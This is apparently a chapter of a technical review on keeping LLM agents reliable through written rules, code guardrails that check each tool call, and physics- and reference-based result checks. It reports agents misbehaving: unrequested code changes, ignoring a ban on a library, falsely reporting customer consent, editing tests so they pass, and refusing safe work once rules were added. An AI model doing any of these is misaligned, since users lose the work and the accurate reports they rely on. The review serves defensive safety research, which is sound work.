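Knowing a rule helps an agent less when its tools make the rule hard to follow. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this in coding agents. They counted 11 kinds of misbehaviour, such as making code changes the user had not requested, acting without reading the necessary files, and failing to do the task. They then tried several remedies on two agent systems, smolagents and OpenHands, both running Gemini-2.5-Flash.

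One remedy was a set of written rules, such as inspecting the relevant files before acting. Another was a set of five special tools, including one that replaces the body of a single function without changing the rest of the file. In the combined version, a second model selected only the rules and tools that suited each task.

| Remedy | Average misbehaviour, smolagents | Average misbehaviour, OpenHands | Failed to do the task, smolagents | Failed to do the task, OpenHands |
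|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 18.2% | 32.1% | 40.1% |
| Rules only | 13.0% | 17.0% | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| All five tools, no rules | 10.5% | 15.8% | 52.6% | 38.8% |
| Selected rules and tools | 6.1% | 12.3% | 23.9% | 24.8% |

The rules reduced smolagents' failures to read the right files from 52.2% to 39.3%. But both smolagents and OpenHands failed more of their tasks with the rules, and OpenHands made unrequested changes to functions slightly more often (18.6% instead of 16.9%). Do and colleagues conclude that the rules changed what the agents were aware of but left them with the same broad tools, such as one that can overwrite a whole file.

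The rise in unrequested changes is small enough that it could be due to chance. The rise in failed tasks is much larger, but a language model judged the failures, and it agreed with human graders in only 72% of cases. The success of the combined version is also hard to credit to any one part, because that version added the selection step too, and agents offered all five tools at once had sometimes picked the wrong one.

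Like all these rules, written knowledge may be followed in one run and ignored in the next. GISclaw's instructions list arcpy, a Python library that needs an ArcGIS licence, as unavailable, but the Qwen model tried to load it anyway after repeated errors in a groundwater analysis. It finished the analysis only when the researchers made the program that runs its code reject arcpy and suggest alternatives. Supplied knowledge therefore reduces errors but can't rule them out, because a model may ignore or misread it. An agent told to check the coordinate system and each school's status should make Faults A and B less often, but it can still draw a 250 m circle around a closed school.

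## Rules in code that check each action before it runs

A guardrail is a program that the harness runs before every tool call, so the agent cannot skip it as it can skip a line in its instructions. A symbolic guardrail consists of ordinary code, such as comparisons and database lookups, so it always gives the same result on the same facts.

### From a request to a verdict

Many harnesses have a built-in place for the check, called a hook. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI, among others. When the model requests a tool, the harness calls the hook and waits for a decision before running the tool. Because the hook is part of the harness, it still blocks a forbidden call when a hostile document has led the model to request one.

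Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a check, which they call a gate, as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The gate can read the database but not change it, and it does not use a language model. If it rejects a call, the tool does not run and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. The agent can then try something else.

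Checking each action in code is useful because many tools accept any well-formed request. Reddy and colleagues studied the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists, but not that the airline's policy allows the cancellation. If the agent forgets the policy and requests a forbidden cancellation, the tool cancels the ticket without an error message. When the small model GPT-4o-mini ran without checks in code, 78% of the failures left wrong data in the database without any tool error.

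The facts that a check relies on have to come from a source that the agent cannot fake. The guardrail in *NOMOS* (2026) updates its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't pass a check by claiming that the user agreed. Each confirmation counts only once, so the agent needs a new one to try again.

Developers must also decide what happens if the check itself fails, for example because it can't read a record. Reddy and colleagues let the call through so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) blocks it. For a prescription, blocking seems better.

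A rule against prescribing a drug to an allergic patient could look like this:

```
before order_medication(patient, drug):
    allergies = read_allergy_list(patient)
    if the list is missing or unreadable:
        block: "Allergy status unknown. Ask a clinician."
    if drug belongs to any group in allergies:
        block: "Recorded allergy to this group. Choose another drug."
    allow
```

Suppose a patient's allergy list contains penicillin and the agent orders amoxicillin, which is a type of penicillin. The code blocks the order even if the agent never opened the list. A weaker rule could require only that the agent has looked up the allergies, but an agent may read "penicillin" and order amoxicillin anyway. The stronger rule works only if someone has entered the allergy in the list, not just in a free-text note, and the hospital has a table that assigns amoxicillin to the penicillin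 group.

A similar rule could stop Fault A by rejecting any buffer call that measures distance on the flat map in Web Mercator. This works only if the agent requests the buffer through a call with named arguments. If the agent submits a script instead, the guardrail would have to work out what the code does. The system built by Sankar and colleagues blocks general shell commands for this reason. Fixed domain tools therefore also make rules easier to write.

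### Six kinds of rule

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University sorted symbolic guardrails into six types and illustrated them with an agent that manages airline tickets.

| Type | Airline example |
|---|---|
| API validation | Before cancelling a ticket, check that it belongs to the user |
| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the user has logged in |
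| Information flow | Keep other passengers' data from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have the program, not the model, ask the user to confirm a cancellation |
| Response template | After a cancellation, show a fixed summary instead of one the model writes |

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions a program offers to other programs. API validation checks a call's arguments against the current data, as the allergy rule does. Temporal logic concerns the order of events, so a guardrail that uses it needs a record of earlier calls. Information-flow control, which restricts where data may go, is more complicated and mainly protects against leaks and hostile instructions.

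User confirmation and response templates are simple ways to address a common problem: a model can wrongly report that a customer agreed to something or that it placed an order. If the program asks the customer and prints the summary itself, the model cannot misreport either.

### How much of a policy fits into code

The Carnegie Mellon researchers first checked whether existing tests of agent safety and security contain enforceable rules. Of the 80 benchmarks they reviewed, 49 gave the agent no safety instructions and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe" (together 85%). Only seven had requirements specific enough to verify, and the remaining five were unclear. One benchmark expects agents to refuse to forge a passport, although nobody has told them that safety comes before the user's wishes.

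Five of the seven benchmarks had rules that apply to every task, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. This makes sense because a developer who knows which tools an agent has can list what it must not do with them. Still, most benchmarks for narrow agents had no such rules.

The researchers then judged whether code could enforce each requirement in policies for three benchmarks. These were τ²-Bench's airline policy, CAR-bench's policy for a voice assistant in a car, and a policy for MedAgentBench, which tests single steps in hospital records.

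| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable in code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Simple checks are enough for 95% of the 93 enforceable requirements. API validation alone covers 81% of those for the airline, 65% for the car and 47% for hospital records. The other five requirements, all clinical, need temporal logic or information-flow control.

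The clinical figures are the least certain because MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own. The researchers created one by having GPT-5.2 write 50 requirements, adding 38 from an automated hazard analysis, and removing those that did not apply. They did this to keep their own preferences out of the policy, but it also means no clinician wrote it, so a real hospital's rules could be easier or harder to encode.

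*PolicyGuard* (2026) seems to contradict the optimistic result. It divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them (67%) need the conversation or an earlier lookup, so a guardrail that examines only the arguments of a call cannot enforce them. The two counts probably differ because the Carnegie Mellon checks can also query the database. Access to the right data matters more than sophisticated logic for rules such as one that compares a ticket's owner with the user, which needs a lookup but only a line or two of code.

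### Agents with and without the rules

The Carnegie Mellon researchers then implemented the rules in code and ran agents with and without them. All agents had the full policy in their instructions, so the comparison measures the effect of enforcing the rules as well as stating them. For MedAgentBench, they tested two versions without enforcement. One gave the agent two general tools for sending web requests to the record server, and the other gave it eight narrower tools.

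| Benchmark and model | Tools | Runs that broke a rule | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | Original | 52% | 36% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | Original plus rules | 0% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | Original | 20% | 68% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | Original plus rules | 0% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | Original | 21% | 59% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | Original plus rules | 0% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | Two general tools | 39% | 64% |
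| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | Eight narrow tools | 23% | 59% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | Eight narrow tools plus rules | 0% | 67% |

The drop in violations was statistically significant in every comparison (p < 0.01). The researchers also wrote 50 clinical tasks in which the user tries to talk the agent into breaking a rule. GPT-5 broke the rule in 78% of runs with the general tools and 62% with the narrow ones, but never when code enforced the rules.

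The improvement in solved tasks is less certain. It was significant on CAR-bench (p < 0.01). On MedAgentBench, it was significant compared with the eight narrow tools (p < 0.01) but not with the two general tools (p = 0.27). On the airline tasks, it was not significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.18) or for GPT-5 (p = 1.00), which solved only one more task out of 50. These rules did no obvious harm to the agents' usefulness.

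The rules may not account for all of the clinical improvement. To check some of them, the researchers added arguments to six of the eight tools, such as one requiring the agent to state whose record it was using. Having to provide that information could itself have made the agent more careful.

The violation rates without rules may also be slightly too high. To test an unguarded call, the researchers sometimes asked the model again for the extra information that a rule needed, and counted the run as unsafe if the model could not supply it. The action may have been harmless in some of those runs. In 10% of GPT-5's airline runs and 9.7% of its clinical runs with general tools, they could not determine whether the agent had broken a rule.

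### What zero violations covers

The table shows zero violations for guarded agents because the researchers used the same rules to block violations and to detect them. The guarantee against violations is valuable, but it covers only the rules that somebody wrote correctly.

For MedAgentBench, the researchers wrote 23 rules from a policy with 57 requirements. Another 23 requirements could not be enforced in code, one was already part of the benchmark, and the researchers left out ten because encoding them required medical expertise, such as knowing the right dosage units for each drug. More than half of the policy therefore had no rule to enforce it. Some of the missing dosage rules may well matter more to a patient than the rules that were easy to write. Even with the rules in place, the agent failed a third of its tasks.

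The requirements that resist encoding fall into four groups:

- **Invention.** The airline agent must not provide information that neither the user nor a tool supplied. A program can check whether a flight number exists, but not whether every sentence in a reply has a basis.
- **Judgement.** The agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it, and customers can ask in many ways.
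- **Tone.** A medical assistant has to remain neutral.
- **Conversational procedure.** The agent should ask for a customer's details before the details of her trip, but the questions are ordinary text and not tool calls.

Developers can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one. The Carnegie Mellon researchers suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule perfectly, but the rule would also block a customer who writes "I want my money back". The developer has to decide whether perfect enforcement justifies turning away such customers.

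In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 48 invented cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for meetings about cancer patients, or updated the status of recommended follow-up scans. Most cases also had a second version with a plausible but misleading statement in an outside document. Three radiologists had defined what a correct record could, must and must not contain, and the study measured errors against those definitions rather than against the rules.

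All agents worked under basic controls such as user permissions. The researchers then added 11 rules that checked, for example, whether a cited source exists and is current, and whether a claimed phone call is documented. The share of runs with a serious error fell from 19.4% to 16.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a decrease of 6.1 percentage points to an increase of 0.5, so the rules may have had no effect.

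In one case, a letter from another hospital places a patient's collapsed lung on the wrong side. The letter exists, is current and belongs to the right patient, so an agent can copy the error and still satisfy every rule about sources. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of these runs, and just as often when they made no serious error, so overlooking the evidence was not the main problem. More than half of the seriously wrong statements they wrote cited that document.

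The rules did stop some dangerous entries. In one case, a CT scan had shown a blood clot in a patient's lung, and no one had yet passed this on. The agent recorded this correctly, but it also added a finding from the previous day's X-ray, marked as already communicated. A reader could have concluded that someone had reported the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. The agent then removed the statement and asked for someone to be told about the clot.

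However, a record can still be wrong after a justified block. Among runs with rules, some of which also had a model-based check, 24% of those with at least one justified block still ended with a serious error. Some agents removed only the part that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

A guardrail with a mathematical proof still enforces only the rules written into its code. Sankar and colleagues wrote policies for airline, retail and telecom agents in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that their program allows a call only if the encoded policy permits it. No forbidden calls ran, but the code covered only the parts of each policy that a tool check can enforce. A language model that judged the runs against the full policy flagged 6.5% of them, compared with 9.7% without the guardrail. These judgements are approximate, but they suggest that agents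 still broke requirements that were not in the code.

### Do guardrails make agents less useful?

A guardrail can block legitimate work, either because a rule is wrong or because the agent gives up after a refusal. The usual reply is that a good refusal tells the agent what to fix. The Carnegie Mellon researchers saw in their transcripts that agents often found an allowed way to complete the task after an error message named the broken requirement.

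Reddy and colleagues also found that four gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same improvement. Pass^5 rose from 8% to 26%. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a similar gain in success of 15 percentage points after a gate refused 33 calls.

These results are not fully independent, because both use τ²-bench's airline tasks, as does part of the Carnegie Mellon study. Those tasks suit guardrails because some customers push for things the policy forbids, while the tools allow nearly everything. In the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already enforce many rules, gates brought no improvement. Developers who control a tool can put the rule directly inside it.

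The gates can vary in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but 40 of the 42 calls that the baggage gate blocked were part of the correct solution. A symbolic rule works the same way every time, so it repeats any mistake it contains. Developers therefore need to test each rule on legitimate requests as well as forbidden ones.

In the radiology test, only 36% of the blocks were justified. Half of the unnecessary ones came from one default, which rejected any statement about status that had no rule of its own. The justified share ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 73% for the much smaller Gemma-4-31B, perhaps because a more accurate agent makes fewer real errors for the rules to catch. The agents could revise their entries, and their success rate did not fall. In a hospital, though, each false alarm might take up somebody's time.

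*TACT-Bench* (2026) tested a guard named Policy-Guard in 1,242 harmless runs and found that these runs almost always failed when the guard never approved an authorised call. It held 175 authorised calls until the agent had completed a missing step, such as getting explicit confirmation. It never approved another 147 authorised calls, which occurred in 101 runs, and 100 of those runs failed.

How well a rule works also depends on where it is applied. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares two ways of making an agent verify a customer's identity before it changes any data. One divided the work into phases and limited the available tools in each. It cut the success rate from 46% to 20%, and 4.4% of changes still happened before verification, about as many as without any control. The other checked only the calls that change data and left the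 agent otherwise unrestricted. None of its 467 changes happened before verification, and the success rate was 49%.

Few experiments test whether explaining a refusal helps. Sankar and colleagues tested this with five Qwen models, whose success rate was 72.7% without a guardrail. With a guardrail that returned only a notice that the call had not run, the rate was 68.9%. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, the rate was 70.9%, and the number of blocked actions that agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48. Explanations helped four of the five models but not the largest, whose success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once per version, so some differences may be noise. *ToolSafe* (2026) likewise finds that agents complete more harmless tasks when a guardrail returns feedback than when it ends the run, although its guardrail is itself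 a model.

An explanation cannot help if the policy permits no way to do the job. In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, agents could read data but not change it. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks, but also from 53.1% to 12.5% for harmless tasks. An agent can also get stuck after a refusal. In one airline task, the agent kept being blocked by the same check and failed all five attempts.

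### Steps that the agent leaves out

A guardrail that checks tool calls can't catch an agent's failure to make a call it should have made. This gap is serious because such omissions are common. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 580 office tasks, such as scheduling meetings and handling orders, and sorted the failures into five types.

| Failure type | Example | Share of a model's failures |
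|---|---|---|
| Missing call | Creates an event without checking for conflicts | 36–57% |
| Repeated calls | Calls the same unsuitable tool again and again | 20–32% |
| Wrong tool | Looks up free slots instead of conflicts | 13–25% |
| Wrong or missing arguments | Writes a date in the wrong format | 5–17% |
| Wrong order | Cancels an order before checking eligibility | 1–4% |

Missing calls were the most common type of error for every model. Code can catch a missing call if a later call depends on it, as creating an event depends on the conflict check. Omissions at the end of a task are harder to catch. When GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 described a referral in a patient's plan but never ordered it, there was no later call to block. A developer could require the agent to report completion by calling a dedicated tool, which would trigger a rule that compares the plan with the orders. The agent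 would then need to list its planned orders in a structured form, because code cannot reliably find them in prose.

Naik and colleagues built three guardrails for these failures. One checks the arguments of each call, another checks for steps the agent skipped, and a third checks for irrelevant or redundant calls. If a guardrail finds a problem, it returns feedback, and the agent can retry up to twice. If the retries also fail, the harness blocks the call and alerts a person.

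The guardrails raised the models' scores by between 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Adding safety instructions to the prompt helped every model less than the guardrails did, and changed the scores of the three strongest by less than half a point. With Claude Opus 4.5, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed tasks (19.9%) into successes and caused two of 429 successful tasks (0.5%) to fail.

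The paper describes the guardrails as rule-based, but all three rely on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make decisions, so they cannot guarantee anything. The same model also helped write the tasks and graded the results, which may have steered the agents towards answers it would grade as correct. Its grades were probably fairly accurate, since they agreed with those of human graders in 56 of 60 cases. An ordinary program could do part of the guardrails' work, such as checking date formats, but working out which steps an unfamiliar request needs takes judgement.

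### Where the rules come from

Someone has to turn an organisation's expectations into code. If the organisation has a written policy, a developer can translate it sentence by sentence. In *NOMOS*, each rule stores the original sentence next to the condition that enforces it, so a reviewer can compare the two. The conditions come from a fixed list of 34 tested checks, which limits what a badly translated rule can do.

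Clinical guidelines can supply some of the expertise that the Carnegie Mellon researchers lacked. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a system that turns each guideline into a set of rules and a decision graph. A language model extracts the facts from a patient's record, and ordinary code then calculates scores and follows the graph. The same facts always lead to the same decision, and a doctor can trace each step. But if the model misreads the record, the code will apply the guideline to the wrong facts.

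Records of past failures are another source. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, worked from 461 records of coding agents that had gone wrong. For each, they identified the harmful action, the situation that led to it and the evidence in the record. They then removed details that applied to only one project and merged overlapping findings, which left 15 rules. Each rule also notes the stage of work it applies to. A simplified version of one looks like this:

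| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| When | A test reveals a bug that the agent has to fix |
| Do not | Change the test so that it passes |
| Unless | The user asked for a correction to the test |
| Instead | Fix the program and run the test again |

The "unless" part keeps the rule from blocking legitimate work, and the "instead" part gives the agent something to do after a refusal.

Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 new tasks, each with a trap such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code, running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and full success rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. However, the agent refused or abandoned work it could safely have done in 19.3% of runs with the rules and in none without them. The human reviewers could tell which runs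 used the rules, and this may have influenced their judgement.

AgentGuard adds the relevant rules to the model's context as text, so it does not block any action. An agent can ignore these rules, just as it can ignore the skills and instructions described earlier. A developer could enforce some of them in code. For example, the rule about tests could become a check that rejects changes to test files unless the user has approved them.

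Rules learned from failures also cover only the failures that somebody noticed. This is a particular problem for professional software, because silent errors may go unrecorded. A planning department would quickly collect examples of crashed scripts and missing files, but it might have no record of a buffer half as wide as it should have been.

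## Checking results against physics, geometry and known answers

A rule in code can stop a forbidden action, but a permitted action can still give a wrong result, such as a map that includes closed schools. To catch such an error, somebody has to compare the result with something other than the agent's account of it.

In software testing, an "oracle" is an independent way to tell whether a result is right. Physics and geometry supply many oracles for professional software because they limit what a correct answer can look like. An oracle keeps errors from spreading but does not remove them, and no kind of oracle detects every error.

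| Oracle | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic solution | Compares the software with a formula on a case simple enough to have one | Errors that arise only in complicated cases |
| Conservation law | Checks that whatever enters a system either leaves or stays in it | A wrong amount, correctly accounted for |
| Mesh refinement | Repeats the run with smaller cells or time steps to see whether the answer settles | Wrong equations or inputs |
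| Geometric validity | Checks that shapes close and do not cross themselves | A valid shape of the wrong size or in the wrong place |
| Second method | Computes the same quantity in another way | A mistake that both methods share |
| Regression cases | Reruns solved problems after every change to the software | Situations unlike the solved problems |

Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, combined an analytic solution with refinement to test GEOS, a simulator of fluids and rock underground. Their test case is a 10 m column of water-filled porous material that suddenly comes under load. At first the water carries the load. It then drains out through the loaded end, so the pressure falls and the column shortens. The theory of consolidation gives the pressure p at distance x from the drained end and time t:

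p(x, t) = (4w/π) Σ [sin(λₘx) / (2m + 1)] exp(−cλₘ²t), with λₘ = (2m + 1)π / 2L and m = 0, 1, 2, …

Here w is the load per unit area, L is the length of the column, and c sets how fast the water drains. With 40 cells and time steps of up to 0.25 seconds, the simulated pressure was off by as much as 1.05%. Doubling the number of cells reduced the error only to 0.99%. Cutting the time step to a quarter as well reduced it to 0.33%. Most of the error therefore came from the time step.

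No agent took part in these runs, so they test the simulator and not an agent's use of it. Refinement also can't reveal a wrong equation. The solution to the faulty methane equation in Chiang and He's graphene simulation would probably still converge as the cells shrank, because the software would be solving the wrong equation more accurately.

### Checking one buffer

A program can check the planner's map with very little computation by measuring the ground area of the buffer around one isolated school and comparing it with the 0.785 km² of a true 500 m circle. At latitude 60°, a buffer drawn in stretched map units (Fault A) covers only a quarter of that area.

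The check needs some tolerance because GIS software draws circles as polygons. A tolerance of 2% would accept a 20-sided polygon and still catch Fault A anywhere more than about 8° from the equator. Nearer the equator, the stretch reduces a circle's area by less than 2%, so missing the fault does little harm.

Checking each circle's area never catches Fault B, because a circle around a closed school also covers 0.785 km². A check of geometric validity finds neither fault because all the circles are valid shapes. The total area could reveal Fault B, but only if the program has an up-to-date count of open schools from a source outside the layer, such as the education office.

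### Three layers of checks in structural design

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs beams, trusses and frames from a written request. Language model agents choose the dimensions and materials. OpenSeesPy, an established engineering program, then computes the forces and movements with the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces and solves for all of them together. The system has separate layers of checks for errors in the calculation software, the model of the structure and the design itself.

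The first layer tests the calculation software on ten solved problems, two for each of five types of structure. Single-span beams have exact formulas. A beam resting on supports at both ends, under an even load, sags in the middle by

δ = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

where w is the load per metre, L the span, E the stiffness of the material and I a measure of the cross-section's resistance to bending. A concrete beam that is 6 m long, 0.3 m wide and 0.6 m deep, with E = 30 GPa and a load of 10 kN per metre, should sag by 1.04 mm. The software has to come within 1% of such formulas. The longer beams, trusses and frames mostly lack simple formulas, so Luo and colleagues compared them with separate models in ANSYS, a commercial program, and allowed differences of 2% or 3%. All ten cases passed. Any change to the calculation software has to pass them again before the agents can use it.

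The second layer checks the model of the structure before the calculation. A program confirms that the model has at least one node (a point where parts meet), at least one restraint (a direction in which a node is held fixed), and correctly applied loads. A faulty model can still pass. A flat structure needs at least three restraints to stay in place, but the program accepts one, and it accepts a 12 m beam even if the user asked for 9 m. The system therefore also shows the user a drawing with the dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for confirmation. In the experiments a script confirmed the drawing automatically, so they didn't measure how often a person would notice a misread span.

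The third layer compares the computed behaviour with limits from the building code. A simply supported beam or a truss may sag by at most 1/250 of its span, which is 36 mm for a 9 m beam. The limit is 1/200 for cantilevers (beams fixed at one end) and 1/300 for frames and for beams with several spans. Stress must not exceed the material's design strength, and the compressed bars of a truss must not be too slender.

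If a design breaks a limit, the program returns the actual value, the limit, the difference between them and a suggested repair, such as a deeper beam. The language model then revises the design, for up to ten rounds. A second loop adjusts designs that already comply, to save material or improve safety.

| Structure | Designs within the limits, without the loops | With the loops |
|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 100% | 100% |
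| Cantilever | 100% | 100% |
| Beam with several spans | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 0% | 93.3% |
| All 44 cases | 56.8% | 98.6% |

A single prompt, a single agent with tools and a team of five agents all reached 56.8% without the loops, so adding agents did not help. On a subset of nine cases, removing the repair loop lowered compliance from 100% to 71.1%. Replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference, but that comparison covered only five cases.

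About six of the 440 runs still produced designs that failed, all of them frames. The loops could not fix these designs because their faults were in the overall layout, and the loops can change only the size and material of the parts. The system marked the designs as failed and listed the limits they broke, so the failures did not go unnoticed.

The 98.6% figure has the same weakness as the zero violations in the guardrail experiments, because the program that judged the designs also guided the repairs. The figure means only that the designs satisfy the encoded limits under the loads the agent entered. If the agent misreads a load of 25 kN per metre as 15, a beam that is too weak can pass every automatic check.

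### Four kinds of simulation error

Taverniers and colleagues went further and checked whether a simulation matched the user's request. Their harness prepares GEOS simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. A GEOS input file can use roughly 275 kinds of element and nearly 3,000 attributes, so a language model can make many different mistakes in it. They describe four kinds of error and address each with a different part of the harness.

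| Error | Part of the harness that meets it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes input that the simulator can't accept | Documentation and examples, automatic corrections, and a check of the file's structure | Documentation and examples raised well-formed files from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20 |
| Valid parts form an inconsistent set-up, or one that nobody requested | Ordinary code that calculates the physical set-up, with checks before the run | Accepted simulations rose from 0 of 20 to 20 of 20 |
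| A correction damages parts that worked | Repairs limited to one named place in the file | All three planted defects corrected, with the required set-up intact |
| A finished run hides an error | Physics checks, and a comparison of the output with the request | Without checks on the input, two of seven planted defects passed the run and the physics checks |

The first two results come from an experiment with 80 attempts, 20 for each version of the harness. Every version ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on two problems, a plume of gas rising through rock and a pair of wells. With documentation and examples, every input file had a valid structure, but no simulation was acceptable. In the plume problem, the initial pressure and temperature were wrong in all ten attempts. In the well problem, nine of ten files set well pressures that did not fit the pressure of the surrounding rock.

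The harness then used tested code instead of the model to compute the initial state and the well pressures from the request and the fluid's properties, and all 20 simulations passed. The model was no better at physics, but it no longer had to do these calculations, just as an agent with a domain tool doesn't have to do a buffer calculation itself. The automatic corrections also mattered, since only nine of 20 saved files passed without them, even with the calculated set-up.

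A failure during development led to the limits on repairs. A language model rewrote a whole input file to clear some warnings and also deleted the event that drove the calculation. The simulator then exited without taking a time step. In the later tests, the model could change only one named attribute or element at a time. Those tests used three defects that the harness already had a way to repair, so they don't show how it handles unfamiliar ones.

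Physics checks are not enough, because a simulation can pass them without matching the request. One task called for injecting 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then monitoring the site without injection until day 3,650. Agents instead wrote files that set the rate to 5 or 10 kg per second and never stopped the injection. The carbon dioxide in the rock increased by exactly the amount injected, so the conservation check passed. At 10 kg per second until the last day, the site would have received 12.5 times the requested mass. Comparing the stored mass with the requested 252,288,000 kg reveals the error.

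In the test with seven planted defects, the checks on the input file were switched off to see what the other checks would catch. Four defects stopped the simulator at the start, and an impossible porosity failed the physics checks. The remaining two went undetected. In one, the solid rock had a negative density, which the physics checks missed because they read only the density of the fluid. In the other, the layer that should seal the gas in was as permeable as the storage layer below it. That value is physically possible, and the simulated period was too short for it to change any checked output.

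The complete harness rejects the negative density before the run. Its general check on permeability is looser. It passes a file if at least one value in it is within a factor of 12 of the requested one, so it could accept the right values in the wrong layers.

Taverniers and colleagues tested the harness on the same two problems they used to develop it, so its score of 20 out of 20 does not show how well it would do on new ones. Even on similar problems, the true success rate could be as low as 84%, because 20 is a small sample. The researchers have not yet shown that the results of their most complex simulations, which couple flow with faults in the rock, converge as the mesh becomes finer.

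### Models that run and answer wrongly

Many agents treat a successful run as a sign that their work is finished. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, tested how much a successful run proves. Their agents built factory simulations that jump from one event to the next, such as a part arriving or a machine breaking down. The researchers wrote a reference model for each of the 18 tasks. They counted an agent's model as valid if its throughput and machine use were within 5% of the reference, and its queue lengths and waiting times within 15%.

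Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts. The main experiment also included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and reduced sets of tools. Of its 243 attempts, 207 produced valid models and six ran out of tokens. The other 30 produced models that built and ran normally but gave wrong answers, so a check that each model builds and runs caught none of them.

The researchers then wrote eight checks on a model's behaviour. One was Little's law, which holds for any stable queue:

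L = λW

One check used Little's law, L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the system, λ is their arrival rate and W is the average time each one spends there. Another tested whether any worker was busy while the station they served was stopped.

| Silent error | Models | Flagged by the behaviour checks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker counted as busy during breaks | 15 | 15 |
| Demand doubled when it had already doubled | 9 | 0 |
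| Wrong unit of time | 3 | 1 |
| Priority rule that nobody requested | 2 | 0 |
| Forklift handling unlike the description | 1 | 0 |

The check flagged a wrong unit of time only once, and that was a coincidence caused by the short period it covered. Little's law can't detect such an error. If an agent reads minutes as hours, parts arrive 60 times less often and stay 60 times longer, so the product λW does not change. The models that wrongly doubled demand were just as consistent, because they correctly simulated a factory with more demand than the one the user had asked about. The request made this mistake easy, because it mentioned that demand had doubled without saying that the starting model already included the increase, and all nine attempts made it.

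Of the 237 finished models, 30 (12.7%) were wrong. The eight behaviour checks flagged 16 of these, along with 21 valid models. Of the 200 models that passed every check, 14 (7%) were wrong, so a model that passed was about half as likely to be wrong as finished models overall. This is probably a best case, since the researchers already knew the agents' typical errors when they wrote the checks.

In a separate test with 45 defects planted in correct models, the build-and-run check detected 4, the behaviour checks detected 11 and the comparison with the reference models detected 32. The comparison missed the other 13, presumably because they changed the measured quantities too little.

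A reference model provides a strong check on results, but it usually takes a lot of work to write because writing it means doing the job. Agents may reduce that work. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rebuild a published model of a workshop that welds steel foundations for offshore wind turbines. It built the model three times in SimPy, a Python simulation library, and each build cost about $2 and took about 14 minutes. The three versions gave 5.11 to 5.14 working days per foundation, while the experts' published model gave 4.84.

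The experts' model was wrong because one of its steps occupied a crane in the wrong part of the building. The corrected model gave 4.98 days, and nine new agent-built models based on a corrected description came within 0.4% of that. Before the correction, the agent-built models closest to the published figure had simplified some of the rules, so agreement with that figure had been a sign of a worse model.

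The rebuilt models were not fully independent of the published one. One of the published model's authors prepared the description, and the same language model built every new version. A mistake in the description would have gone into all of them.

### How well agents test their own work

Coding agents often write tests as well as programs. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune measured the two skills separately in their November 2026 preprint, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. Their 17 tasks involve finite element calculations, such as the bending of a plate or the vibration of a solid block. Fifteen models attempted each task five times without running any code. A program counted as correct if its outputs matched those of a reference program on set inputs. A test counted as successful if it accepted the reference program and rejected every deliberately faulty program for that task.

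| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Fable wrote the most correct programs, but Astra wrote the most successful tests, so a developer should not assume that the model that programs best also tests best. The two scores measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that Luna tests better than it programs.

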